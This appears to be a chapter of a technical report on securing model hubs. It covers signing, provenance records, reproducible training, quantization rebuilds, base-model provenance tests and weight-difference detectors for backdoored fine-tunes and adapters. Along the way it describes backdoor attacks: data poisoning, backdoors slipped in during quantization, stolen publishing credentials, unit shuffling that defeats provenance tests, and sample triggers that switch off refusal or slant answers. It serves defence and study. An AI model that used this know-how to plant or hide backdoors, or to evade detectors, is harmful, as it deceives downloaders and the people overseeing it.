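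Trusted publishing, a related practice, controls who can upload. The registry accepts a short-lived token proving that the upload comes from a particular workflow in a particular project, so an automated workflow doesn't need a stored password or token that someone could steal. Hugging Face introduced its version on 8 June 2026, after npm and PyPI, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). It works with GitHub, GitLab and custom systems. Trusted publishing alone doesn't give downloaders a record of how the model was trained.

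Google proposed SLSA records for models in 2023, treating training as a kind of build and the training data as a component. A record for Mirefield-8B-Chat would include hashes of the training inputs, so a downloader could check some of the record but would have to trust the rest.

| Field | What a verifier can check | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Whether they match the download | Nothing further |
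| Signer | Which account or workflow signed, and when | That the rightful owner controlled it |
| Base model | Whether the hash matches a published model | That training started from that model |
| Training data | Whether the hash matches, if the data is public | That the run used this data and nothing else |
| Training code and settings | Whether the code's hash matches, if it is public | That this code ran with these settings |
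| Machine | Whether a known platform signed the record | The platform, or the publisher if no platform signed |
| Test scores | Whether a rerun gives a similar score, if the test is public | Scores on private tests |

If mirefield signs the record, a verifier has to trust mirefield for the last column. At Level 3, the platform has to generate or verify every field, so a dishonest publisher would have to deceive or compromise the platform to falsify one. Separately from checking the signature, a verifier can examine the weights for evidence of their base model or try to repeat the training run.

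For large models, such records are still mostly at the planning stage. Google's 2023 tools offered experimental support for smaller models, and the existing build services suited only training that didn't need GPUs, the specialised chips used to train most language models. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still listed training data sources and hardware among the details to add to OMS later. Uploaders often don't provide even an unsigned record of where a model came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset.

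Some publishers leave out their data because it is secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues offer a partial solution using a tree of hashes like the one in the transparency log. The trainer puts every data item into the tree and publishes only the hash at the top. The trainer can then prove that a particular document is or isn't in the tree without revealing the other items. Building a tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds.

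This proves what is in the tree, but a dishonest trainer could leave the poisoned documents out of the tree and still train on them. Detecting that would require a proof of the training run itself or special hardware that attests to it. When the paper came out, no method that kept the data secret was practical for producing such a proof for a large model.

### A file swapped after release

Signing works best against tampering that happens after the publisher signs a model. If someone breaks into a hub's storage and replaces the laboratory's weights with a version that has a backdoor, the new file's hash won't match the manifest, so verification fails. This holds whether the attacker changed one weight or all of them, and wherever between the publisher and the user they made the change.

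The attacker could also delete the signature. Most models are unsigned, so a missing signature rarely looks suspicious. To catch the deletion, a user needs a rule that models from this laboratory must have a valid signature. A hub could enforce the same rule for publishers who ask for it.

### An impostor account

Attackers have uploaded models under famous names from accounts made to resemble those of well-known companies. An impostor can sign a model, but the certificate will contain the impostor's identity, so verification fails for anyone who specifies the real company's identity. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub also restricts who can sign for an organisation, which helps users who don't know which identity to specify.

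The user still has to learn the right identity from a reliable source. If a green badge only means "signed", an impostor could get one too. This protection also works only against impersonation, so it doesn't apply to mirefield, which publishes under its own name.

### A stolen publishing credential

An attacker who can sign as the real publisher passes every check. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a project that publishes its web development tools on npm. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had approved it. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release workflow also used.

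When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files, which read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published by the AI company Mistral.

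All the TanStack packages had valid provenance attestations, which accurately named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the GitHub service that ran it. A user who required packages to come from that exact workflow would still have accepted the malicious versions.

Some reports said the packages met SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack by preventing one build from tampering with another's cache. They added that both workflow runs ended in failure, so an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the problem within minutes.

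But isolating builds doesn't help if the attacker can change the source code. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account on 1 June to add malicious code without review. Red Hat's own pipeline then built at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions in August, again with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another case in September.

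Model hubs are open to the same attack. Trusted publishing on Hugging Face is a real improvement because it removes the need for stored tokens, but an attacker who takes over a laboratory's release workflow could still upload a model in its name. Signing at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, would probably fail in a similar way, because the hub would automatically sign anything uploaded from a stolen account. A laboratory that signs under a separate identity right after training is better protected, because an attacker would need both that identity and the hub account.

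The laboratory can check the transparency log for signatures it didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this as a defence against rogue insiders too, but someone has to be watching the log, and some users may already have downloaded the model by the time anyone notices. Recovery is also harder for models than for packages. TanStack's users could open a suspect package and read the malicious code. A laboratory that finds an unexpected signature knows the release is unauthorised, but can't read the weights to find out what the attacker changed.

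### An honest signer with poisoned data

Signature and provenance checks can miss a backdoor introduced through training data. A reputable laboratory might train a model on web documents, unaware that an attacker planted some of them to create a backdoor, and then sign the model in good faith. The signature would be valid and the identity correct, and a complete provenance record would accurately list the poisoned dataset. Every check would pass because nobody lied about the model's origin or tampered with its files.

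Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model only if the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised", but poisoned data can harm a model without anyone tampering with that infrastructure. Provenance becomes useful once someone discovers the poisoning. If every model had a signed record of its training data, a hub could find all the models trained on the poisoned dataset and warn their users. Without such records, it would have to ask thousands of publishers whether they had used it, and many may not remember or reply.

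### Why sign a model that may still be harmful

Signing models has to be justified by what it makes possible once someone finds a problem, because a signature doesn't show how a model behaves. CoSAI acknowledges that publishers still need to test their models.

One benefit of signing is accountability. A publisher can't easily deny having released a model when a public log contains the publisher's signature for it, and a company with customers has a lot to lose from a false claim. Accountability does little to deter whoever runs mirefield, since they can open another account.

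Signatures also help with recalls. When a laboratory discovers that a release is bad, it can publish the hashes so that hubs and users can find every exact copy, even if it has been renamed. An attacker can evade such a list by changing one weight, which changes the hash but leaves the model's behaviour practically the same. Recalls by hash therefore help with honest mistakes and hijacked releases, but not against someone who keeps uploading altered copies.

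The main benefit of a signed hash for screening is that it ties a test result to specific files. Someone who tests a model for backdoors can sign a statement containing the result and the model's hash, and a downloader can check that the hash matches their files. Without the hash, a publisher could submit a clean model for testing and then replace it, and the good result would still appear on the model's page.

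But a result tied to exact files doesn't carry over to a quantized copy, which has different files and often a different publisher. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the maker's signature on such a copy doesn't prove it is faithful to the original. A dishonest maker could add a backdoor during the conversion and still validly sign the copy. To rule that out, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded the software environment used for the conversion.

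## Reproducible builds and the problem of repeating a training run

Repeating a model's conversion to a smaller format takes minutes. Checking a whole model this way would require repeating its training and confirming that the resulting weights are identical. This is much harder, and currently impossible for most models on a hub.

### What a rebuild proves for software

A matching rebuild rules out tampering between the source code and the program. Debian, a Linux distribution, routinely runs such checks. According to Liu and Tsai, over 96% of the packages in one release were identical when Debian built them twice in deliberately different environments.

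The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, shows that a rebuild has to start from source code that hasn't been tampered with. Andres Freund, an engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processor time and traced the cause to XZ. In a report archived by Openwall (2024), he explained that part of the backdoor existed only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions download.

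The attacker, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan, had split the backdoor in two. Julien Malka explains that the malicious program was in the public repository, hidden in compressed files for testing the software. The script that extracted and installed it was in only the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

Rebuilding XZ from a release archive would have produced the same program, including the backdoor, so the check would have passed. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes this point and looks at about 61 important Debian packages. Only 10 used the archive that the code-hosting site generates directly from the repository. A rebuild from the repository would have lacked the script and produced a different program, giving someone a reason to investigate.

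### What it takes to repeat a training run

To repeat a training run, an outsider needs the training data in its original order, the code and all its settings, the random seeds, suitable hardware and enough money. Most publishers release only the weights, so the best test cases are the few "fully open" models that come with their data and code. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, released with intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and scripts to reconstruct the data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds a separate repository for each later stage of training. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), one open project was training a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens in October 2026.

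For many fine-tunes, only the training done after the base model is open. *Project Greenhouse* gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent whose makers released their own training pipeline but started from a model whose original data isn't fully available. If mirefield published everything it did, an auditor could repeat the fine-tuning but probably not the training of the base model.

A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, which sets the initial weights and shuffles the data. Publishing the seed is not enough to make a training run repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces three different random sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Ordinary data-loading software also changes the order of the data when the number of GPUs changes.

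Most auditors cannot afford to repeat a large training run. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU for training a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a trillion tokens takes about 142,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $280,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Apertus, a larger model, was trained on 15 times as many tokens.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Even an auditor with all of this would normally get slightly different weights, because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

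Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 at 32-bit precision. The sum is about 0.20000000 in one order and 0.20000002 in another.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the parts. The split depends on the GPU model and on how many GPUs share the work. Some programs also let each thread add to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from one run to the next on the same machine.

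These differences grow because each training step calculates new weights from the old ones. If every step widened a gap by 1%, a thousand steps would multiply it by about 21,000. Srivastava and colleagues trained a model on three types of GPU with the same software, the same seed and every available setting for repeatability, and the results still diverged. Two such models can have similar overall accuracy but give very different answers to individual inputs.

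Lower precision makes the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two. This change affected 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit format.

An auditor who repeats a training run and gets different weights can't tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering. Allowing for small differences doesn't solve this, since Donaghy and colleagues note that a few added data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

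Developers can remove much of the variation by fixing the order of additions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing this for a frontier model with minimal loss of speed, mainly to make debugging easier. For example, each part of the GPU adds numbers into its own buffer, and the program then combines the buffers in a fixed order. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports three training runs of 2,000 steps that ended with identical weights. On a 1-billion-parameter model, its method was within 0.5% of the speed of ordinary training.

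Running a finished model can also give varying results, which can make a hub's tests hard for others to repeat. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the number of requests a server handles at once, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The company's fix gave identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but cut throughput by about 61.5%, and another team's later version reduced the loss to about 34%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from one major type of layer across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

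### Checking a run with logs and replays

Researchers have proposed several ways for a trainer (the prover) to convince an outsider (the verifier) that a run happened as described.

| Method | What the prover supplies | What the verifier does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged checkpoints | Data, settings and weights saved at intervals | Retrains some stretches and accepts a near match | False logs can pass |
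| Replay with logged rounding | Data, code, hashes and a record of rounding choices | Repeats the run and compares exactly | Costs at least as much as training |
| Bit-for-bit reproducible training | Data, code, checkpoints and a hash for every step | Repeats any step exactly | Training is slower, and someone has to check every step |
| Secure hardware | A report signed by the processors | Checks signatures and hashes | The verifier has to trust the chips |
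| Cryptographic proof | A short mathematical proof | Checks the proof | Proofs of full training take too long to produce |

Jia and colleagues introduced the first method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), to show that someone who claims a model did the work of training it. The verifier repeats the training between two sets of saved weights and checks that the result is close to the second set. It can't require an exact match because of rounding. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents ways to make false logs that pass with little computation, and concludes that a provably robust version would need a better theory of how training works. To keep errors low, a trainer would also have to save the weights at every step, which Srivastava and colleagues estimate takes over 140 times as much storage as their own method.

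*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The verifier also looks for evidence that a given item was in the training data by testing how well the model fits it, because a model temporarily fits data unusually well just after seeing it. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the second check requires the verifier to have the item, so it can't directly find poisoned documents that the trainer left out of the log. Srivastava and colleagues add that the temporary fit may not always occur.

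Srivastava and colleagues designed a method that lets an auditor repeat a training run and match its results exactly. The trainer and the auditor both calculate at 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most differences. Occasionally their results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 would when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a result is near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

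If their final hashes still differ, the two parties compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For 80,000 saved steps this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only one short stretch of training to see who is right. The method worked across three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the larger of the two models tested was GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and Mirefield-8B-Chat is nearly 70 times bigger.

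Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn took exact replay much further with OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of the data and of every addition, made all supported hardware round the same way, and published a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check that the hash matches.

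A median step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so a single GPU of the same type would need about 22 minutes to repeat it and more than three and a half years to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. Checking only some of the steps provides weak evidence against a backdoor. If an attacker tampered with 10 steps and volunteers checked 1,000 at random, they would have about a 12% chance of catching at least one. The volunteers also depend on Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which is proprietary.

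Training OPEN-1B this way was five to seven times slower than normal. Rhyner and colleagues found a faster method for 4-bit training. Numbers with so few digits can often be added at 32-bit precision without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. Their software, CertiSum, checks each result and recalculates it exactly if rounding may have occurred. A 200-step test on an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. For models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, CertiSum added 12% to 60% to training time with larger inputs and up to 77% with smaller ones. These results are promising for models of mirefield's size, though 200 steps is a very short run.

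### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a report of which software they loaded. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to attest to pretraining, fine-tuning and quantization on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The software hashes each data record as the training program reads it, and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The verifier doesn't need to repeat the training or see the data. The overhead was under 11% for common operations.

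The verifier has to trust the chip makers and the security of the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't try to defend against physical attacks and leave side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues) to other work. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

Scale is another difficulty. Current NVIDIA systems can protect the links between GPUs in one machine (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), but large models train on many machines. *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording how models were made, left coordination between several secure machines for future work. Secure hardware therefore looks more practical for fine-tunes like mirefield's, which can fit on one machine.

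With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust the hardware. The trainer converts the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. The verifier can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or the data, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take 2.3 years, even for a network this small.

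Adapter training is more feasible to prove because it changes few weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a proof system for LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on adapter size, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days, which a careful publisher might accept.

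Liang and colleagues prove only how a finished model scores on a test, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The method is useful for checking advertised scores, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the auditor happened to include the trigger in the questions.

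### Rebuilding a quantized copy

A hub has a much better chance of repeating the steps that come after training. Converting a model to another format mostly rearranges its numbers, and quantization rounds them. Neither requires the training data, and both can run on an ordinary processor. A hub could check the smaller copy of Mirefield-8B-Chat by quantizing the full weights itself and comparing the result with the file that mirefield uploaded.

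Liu and Tsai tried this with a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could rebuild just one of the eight files exactly. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight matched on standard PC processors and five on ARM processors. Both copies of an IBM Granite model also matched on a PC. They tested the earlier conversion to the GGUF format on one model, and it matched too.

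| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision weights | Identifies the exact input |
| Version of the conversion software | A newer version wrote different metadata |
| Quantization software release, compiler and processor type | The one file that never matched came from an older release that adapts itself to the publisher's processor |
| Whether the compiler merges multiplication and addition into one step | Merging rounds once instead of twice, and changed three of four formats tested |
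| Precision of each table of weights | For one model, none of 23 formats matched from the format's name alone, and all 23 matched with this information |
| The importance matrix, if the publisher used one | This file records which weights matter most on sample text, and Liu and Tsai could not recreate it exactly |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The rebuild copies these from the publisher |

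Most of this is easy to record automatically. In a separate test, one compiler setting also removed the differences between processors for all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. Liu and Tsai made these copies with llama.cpp, which had not adopted that setting as its default by September 2026.

A near match is much less reassuring than an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that in one model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, an attacker could make about two million small changes that looked like normal differences between machines. They made a few targeted changes that led a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the changes. A hub should therefore require identical weights, or make the quantized copy itself, which avoids the comparison.

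The chat template also needs a separate check. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because the software writes details such as local file paths into the metadata. The metadata also contains the template, so a copy with identical weights could still carry an attack like Mir2k's.

Liu and Tsai didn't test merges or adapters, but the arithmetic is simple. A basic merge takes a weighted average of two models, so to repeat it a hub needs the hashes of both, the proportions and the precision of the calculation. If the method drops weights at random, the hub also needs the seed. Merging in a LoRA means calculating W + BA once and saving the result, which requires the base model, the adapter, its scaling factor and the precision. Different software might still add the terms of BA in a different order, so the record should include the software version.

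An exact match shows that mirefield's smaller copy is faithful to the full weights, but those weights may themselves be harmful. They may even cause harm only after quantization. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such an attack for GGUF, and a faithful rebuild would reproduce it.

### Poisoned data and unreadable datasets

Exactly repeating a training run can expose a trainer who secretly used other data or altered the weights. But if the declared data contains poisoned documents, the repeated run produces the same backdoor, so replay, like a signature, can't expose them.

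Software has this limitation too, since malicious source code produces a malicious program every time. But source code is easier to review than training data. Freund's report on XZ Utils identified the file that contained the malicious script. The dataset for OPEN-1B, a small model by current standards, contains 332 million documents. One person reading a document every minute without a break would need about 630 years to finish, and Apertus used more than 30 times as much text. Software can search for known problems, but a poisoned document may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

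Donaghy and colleagues' audit shows which documents went into a model but not what the model learned from them, so their claim that it lets people be certain which biases a model may have is too strong. Open data becomes more useful if someone discovers a trigger phrase in another way. An auditor can then search the dataset for documents that contain the phrase and perhaps trace who supplied them.

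## Comparing an uploaded model with its base model

A hub that can't repeat mirefield's training can still compare Mirefield-8B-Chat with its base model. Programmers review code changes by reading a diff, a list of added, removed and altered lines, where an unexplained line that opens a network connection stands out. Subtracting the base model's weights from the upload's is as easy as producing a diff, but the result is another 8 billion unreadable numbers, most of them tiny. The subtraction does remove everything the upload inherited from its base model, leaving only the changes mirefield made.

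### Finding the real base model

The comparison only works with the right base model, but a model card may list the wrong one or none. Two models that started from different random weights have their internal parts in different orders, so subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives meaningless numbers.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which calculates one number. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output, so their order is arbitrary and comes from the random starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether two models share a common origin.

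The test takes the same layer from both models and compares every unit in one with every unit in the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. If the models are related, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on; otherwise the order is random. A rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order, and the test converts this into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well. Finally, the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

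Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models from six families, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for standard software to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. To check for false alarms, the researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated. The p-values are exact for unrelated models, so a hub can choose its own false positive rate, and a rate of one in a billion would still catch all 69 pairs.

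An uploader can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after training, which takes almost no computation. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both sets in the same way. The second test pairs the hidden units of the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It gave p-values near zero for every related pair of models, even after the researchers replaced a layer with a newly trained one. There is no proof that the p-values are exact, but across the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be.

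A positive result shows that two models are related, but not necessarily that one was derived from the other, since two fine-tunes of the same base model also match. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers counts as unrelated, although it may have learned some of that model's faults.

Other tests use only a model's output. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the uploaded model and a possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the uploaded model agrees with a set of control models. It identifies a model as the parent only if the uploaded model agrees with it significantly more often than with every other model.

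On two collections totaling over 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. These results depend heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls in the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the identified parents were correct. The test assumes that the uploader isn't trying to evade it. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent output test, makes the same assumption.

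*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact tests based on a model's output, but they require knowing about the base model's training data and take considerable resources to run. A hub has the weights of every upload, so it would normally start with a test that compares weights. The configuration file gives the network's shape, which narrows the search to base models of the same shape unless the uploader has rebuilt the network.

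### The weight difference and its main directions

If W is a weight matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix in the upload, the weight difference is ΔW = W′ − W. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the product of the adapter's two matrices, BA, multiplied by a scaling factor, so the uploader has already published the difference.

Singular value decomposition breaks ΔW into a sum of simple changes, ordered by strength:

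ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, known as a singular value. When an input points along v₁, ΔW adds σ₁ times u₁ to the output.

Suppose a table has two rows and two columns. Its rows are (2, 1) and (0, 3) in the base model, and (2.5, 1.4) and (0.4, 3.5) in the upload. The rows of ΔW are then (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). These four numbers are similar in size, but the decomposition gives one change with strength 0.9 and another with strength 0.1. For the input (1, 1), ΔW adds (0.9, 0.9) to the output. For the input (1, −1), it adds only (0.1, −0.1). Fine-tuning has mostly changed the table's output for inputs whose two numbers are alike, which is hard to see from the four numbers in ΔW.

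A real table with 4,096 rows and columns can have 4,096 such terms, but a few of them often account for much of the change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the strongest directions tend to correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two tables in every layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and measures how closely the model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text) line up with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values for each direction and flags any later prompt that produces a value outside that range.

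The false positive rate falls as WeightWatch processes more conversations. After n − 1 harmless prompts, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 prompts are enough to keep the rate at or below about 1%.

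Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine types of backdoored model whose triggers switched off refusal. For eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with false positive rates below 1%. For the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations. On the five models where the researchers compared it with WeightWatch, an existing method that uses only the model's output did much worse, catching 0.3% to 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false positive rate.

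These are good results for a company that runs a downloaded model and wants to block attacks as they happen. They are less useful to a hub, which has to judge the model before anyone has used the trigger, because WeightWatch can flag the backdoor only if one of the conversations contains the trigger.

WeightWatch can still help a hub find out what a fine-tune is for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Only Qwen had directions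 related to politics; it had six, including Chinese political essays.

A topic can be missing from the strongest directions even if it was in the training data. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and 1.7% to 3.7% of it was political, but none of OLMo's directions was political. If mirefield mixed a small amount of material on industrial control systems into a large programming dataset, that topic might not appear among the strongest directions either.

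Screeners can also compare the two models' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves a readable mark on the difference between them. Activation-matched finetuning, described below, makes this comparison after removing the differences that ordinary training would produce.

### Classifiers trained on adapters

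A hub could also train a classifier on adapters already known to be clean or backdoored, without interpreting the weight changes itself. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced such a classifier and PADBench, a benchmark of 13,300 adapters for training it. The classifier stacks the changes to two weight matrices in each attention layer and feeds them to a neural network like those used for images. It can check an adapter without knowing the trigger or running the model.

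*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj et al., 2026) tested how well PEFTGuard detects attacks that were not in its training data. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Detector | Same attack as in training | Unfamiliar attacks, range | Unfamiliar attacks, average |
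|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | 0.996 to 1.000 | 0.66 to 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Z-PEFT | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.87 |

Z-PEFT, the researchers' own detector, describes ΔW for each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) with 16 numbers instead of about 524,000. Most are singular values or simple summaries of them, such as the largest singular value's share of the total, which would be 0.9 in the two-by-two example. Pitzalis and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions because it teaches the model one specific response. A simpler detector that uses only a single layer was mostly no better than chance.

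The drop on unfamiliar attacks matters because a hub can't choose which attack it will face. *PEFTGuard* had reported that its classifier transfers to new attacks and resists attempts to evade it, but in these results the transfer is uneven. Even the unfamiliar attacks in this test were fairly similar to the familiar ones, with the same base model, Llama-2-7B, and the same task of sorting news articles by topic. AUROC also doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold, which a hub would have to decide without knowing how many of its adapters are bad.

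Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *LoRAScan* that when a detector flags a whole adapter, the user has to discard it, which is a waste if the alarm was false, or find another way to make it safe. LoRAScan instead checks each prompt as it passes through the adapter and rejects those that cause sudden spikes in the activations. It stopped 98.49% of triggered prompts on a standard benchmark. A hub could recommend such a tool for doubtful adapters, but it would protect only the users who run it.

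### Matching activations with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need examples of backdoored models or any knowledge of the trigger. It trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not a backdoor that those prompts never activate. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that come near the trigger.

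The researchers start with about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. For each prompt x, they record the suspect's activations sₗ(x) at every layer l, taken at the last token of the prompt. They then train the clean model to reduce the average squared distance between its own activations rₗ(x) and the suspect's:

minimise (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

N is the number of prompts. Training changes only the clean model's weights, and it uses no labels and no text generated by the suspect model.

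After training, each new prompt gets a residual score that measures how much the two models still differ on it. One version adds up the distances ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖ over all layers. The other adds up 1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)), which compares only the directions of the activations. The cosine version usually separated the hidden behaviours more clearly.

Haselhorst and colleagues score 518 groups of ten prompts to find where a suspect model behaves oddly. The prompts cover a wide range of ordinary requests. A language model wrote them without knowing that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor then reads the ranked list from the top.

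In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter in general, which do not trigger the backdoor, scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored almost 3 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger.

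Another backdoor made a model favour redistribution, but only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The two conditions showed up in separate groups, one about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer and the other about education policy.

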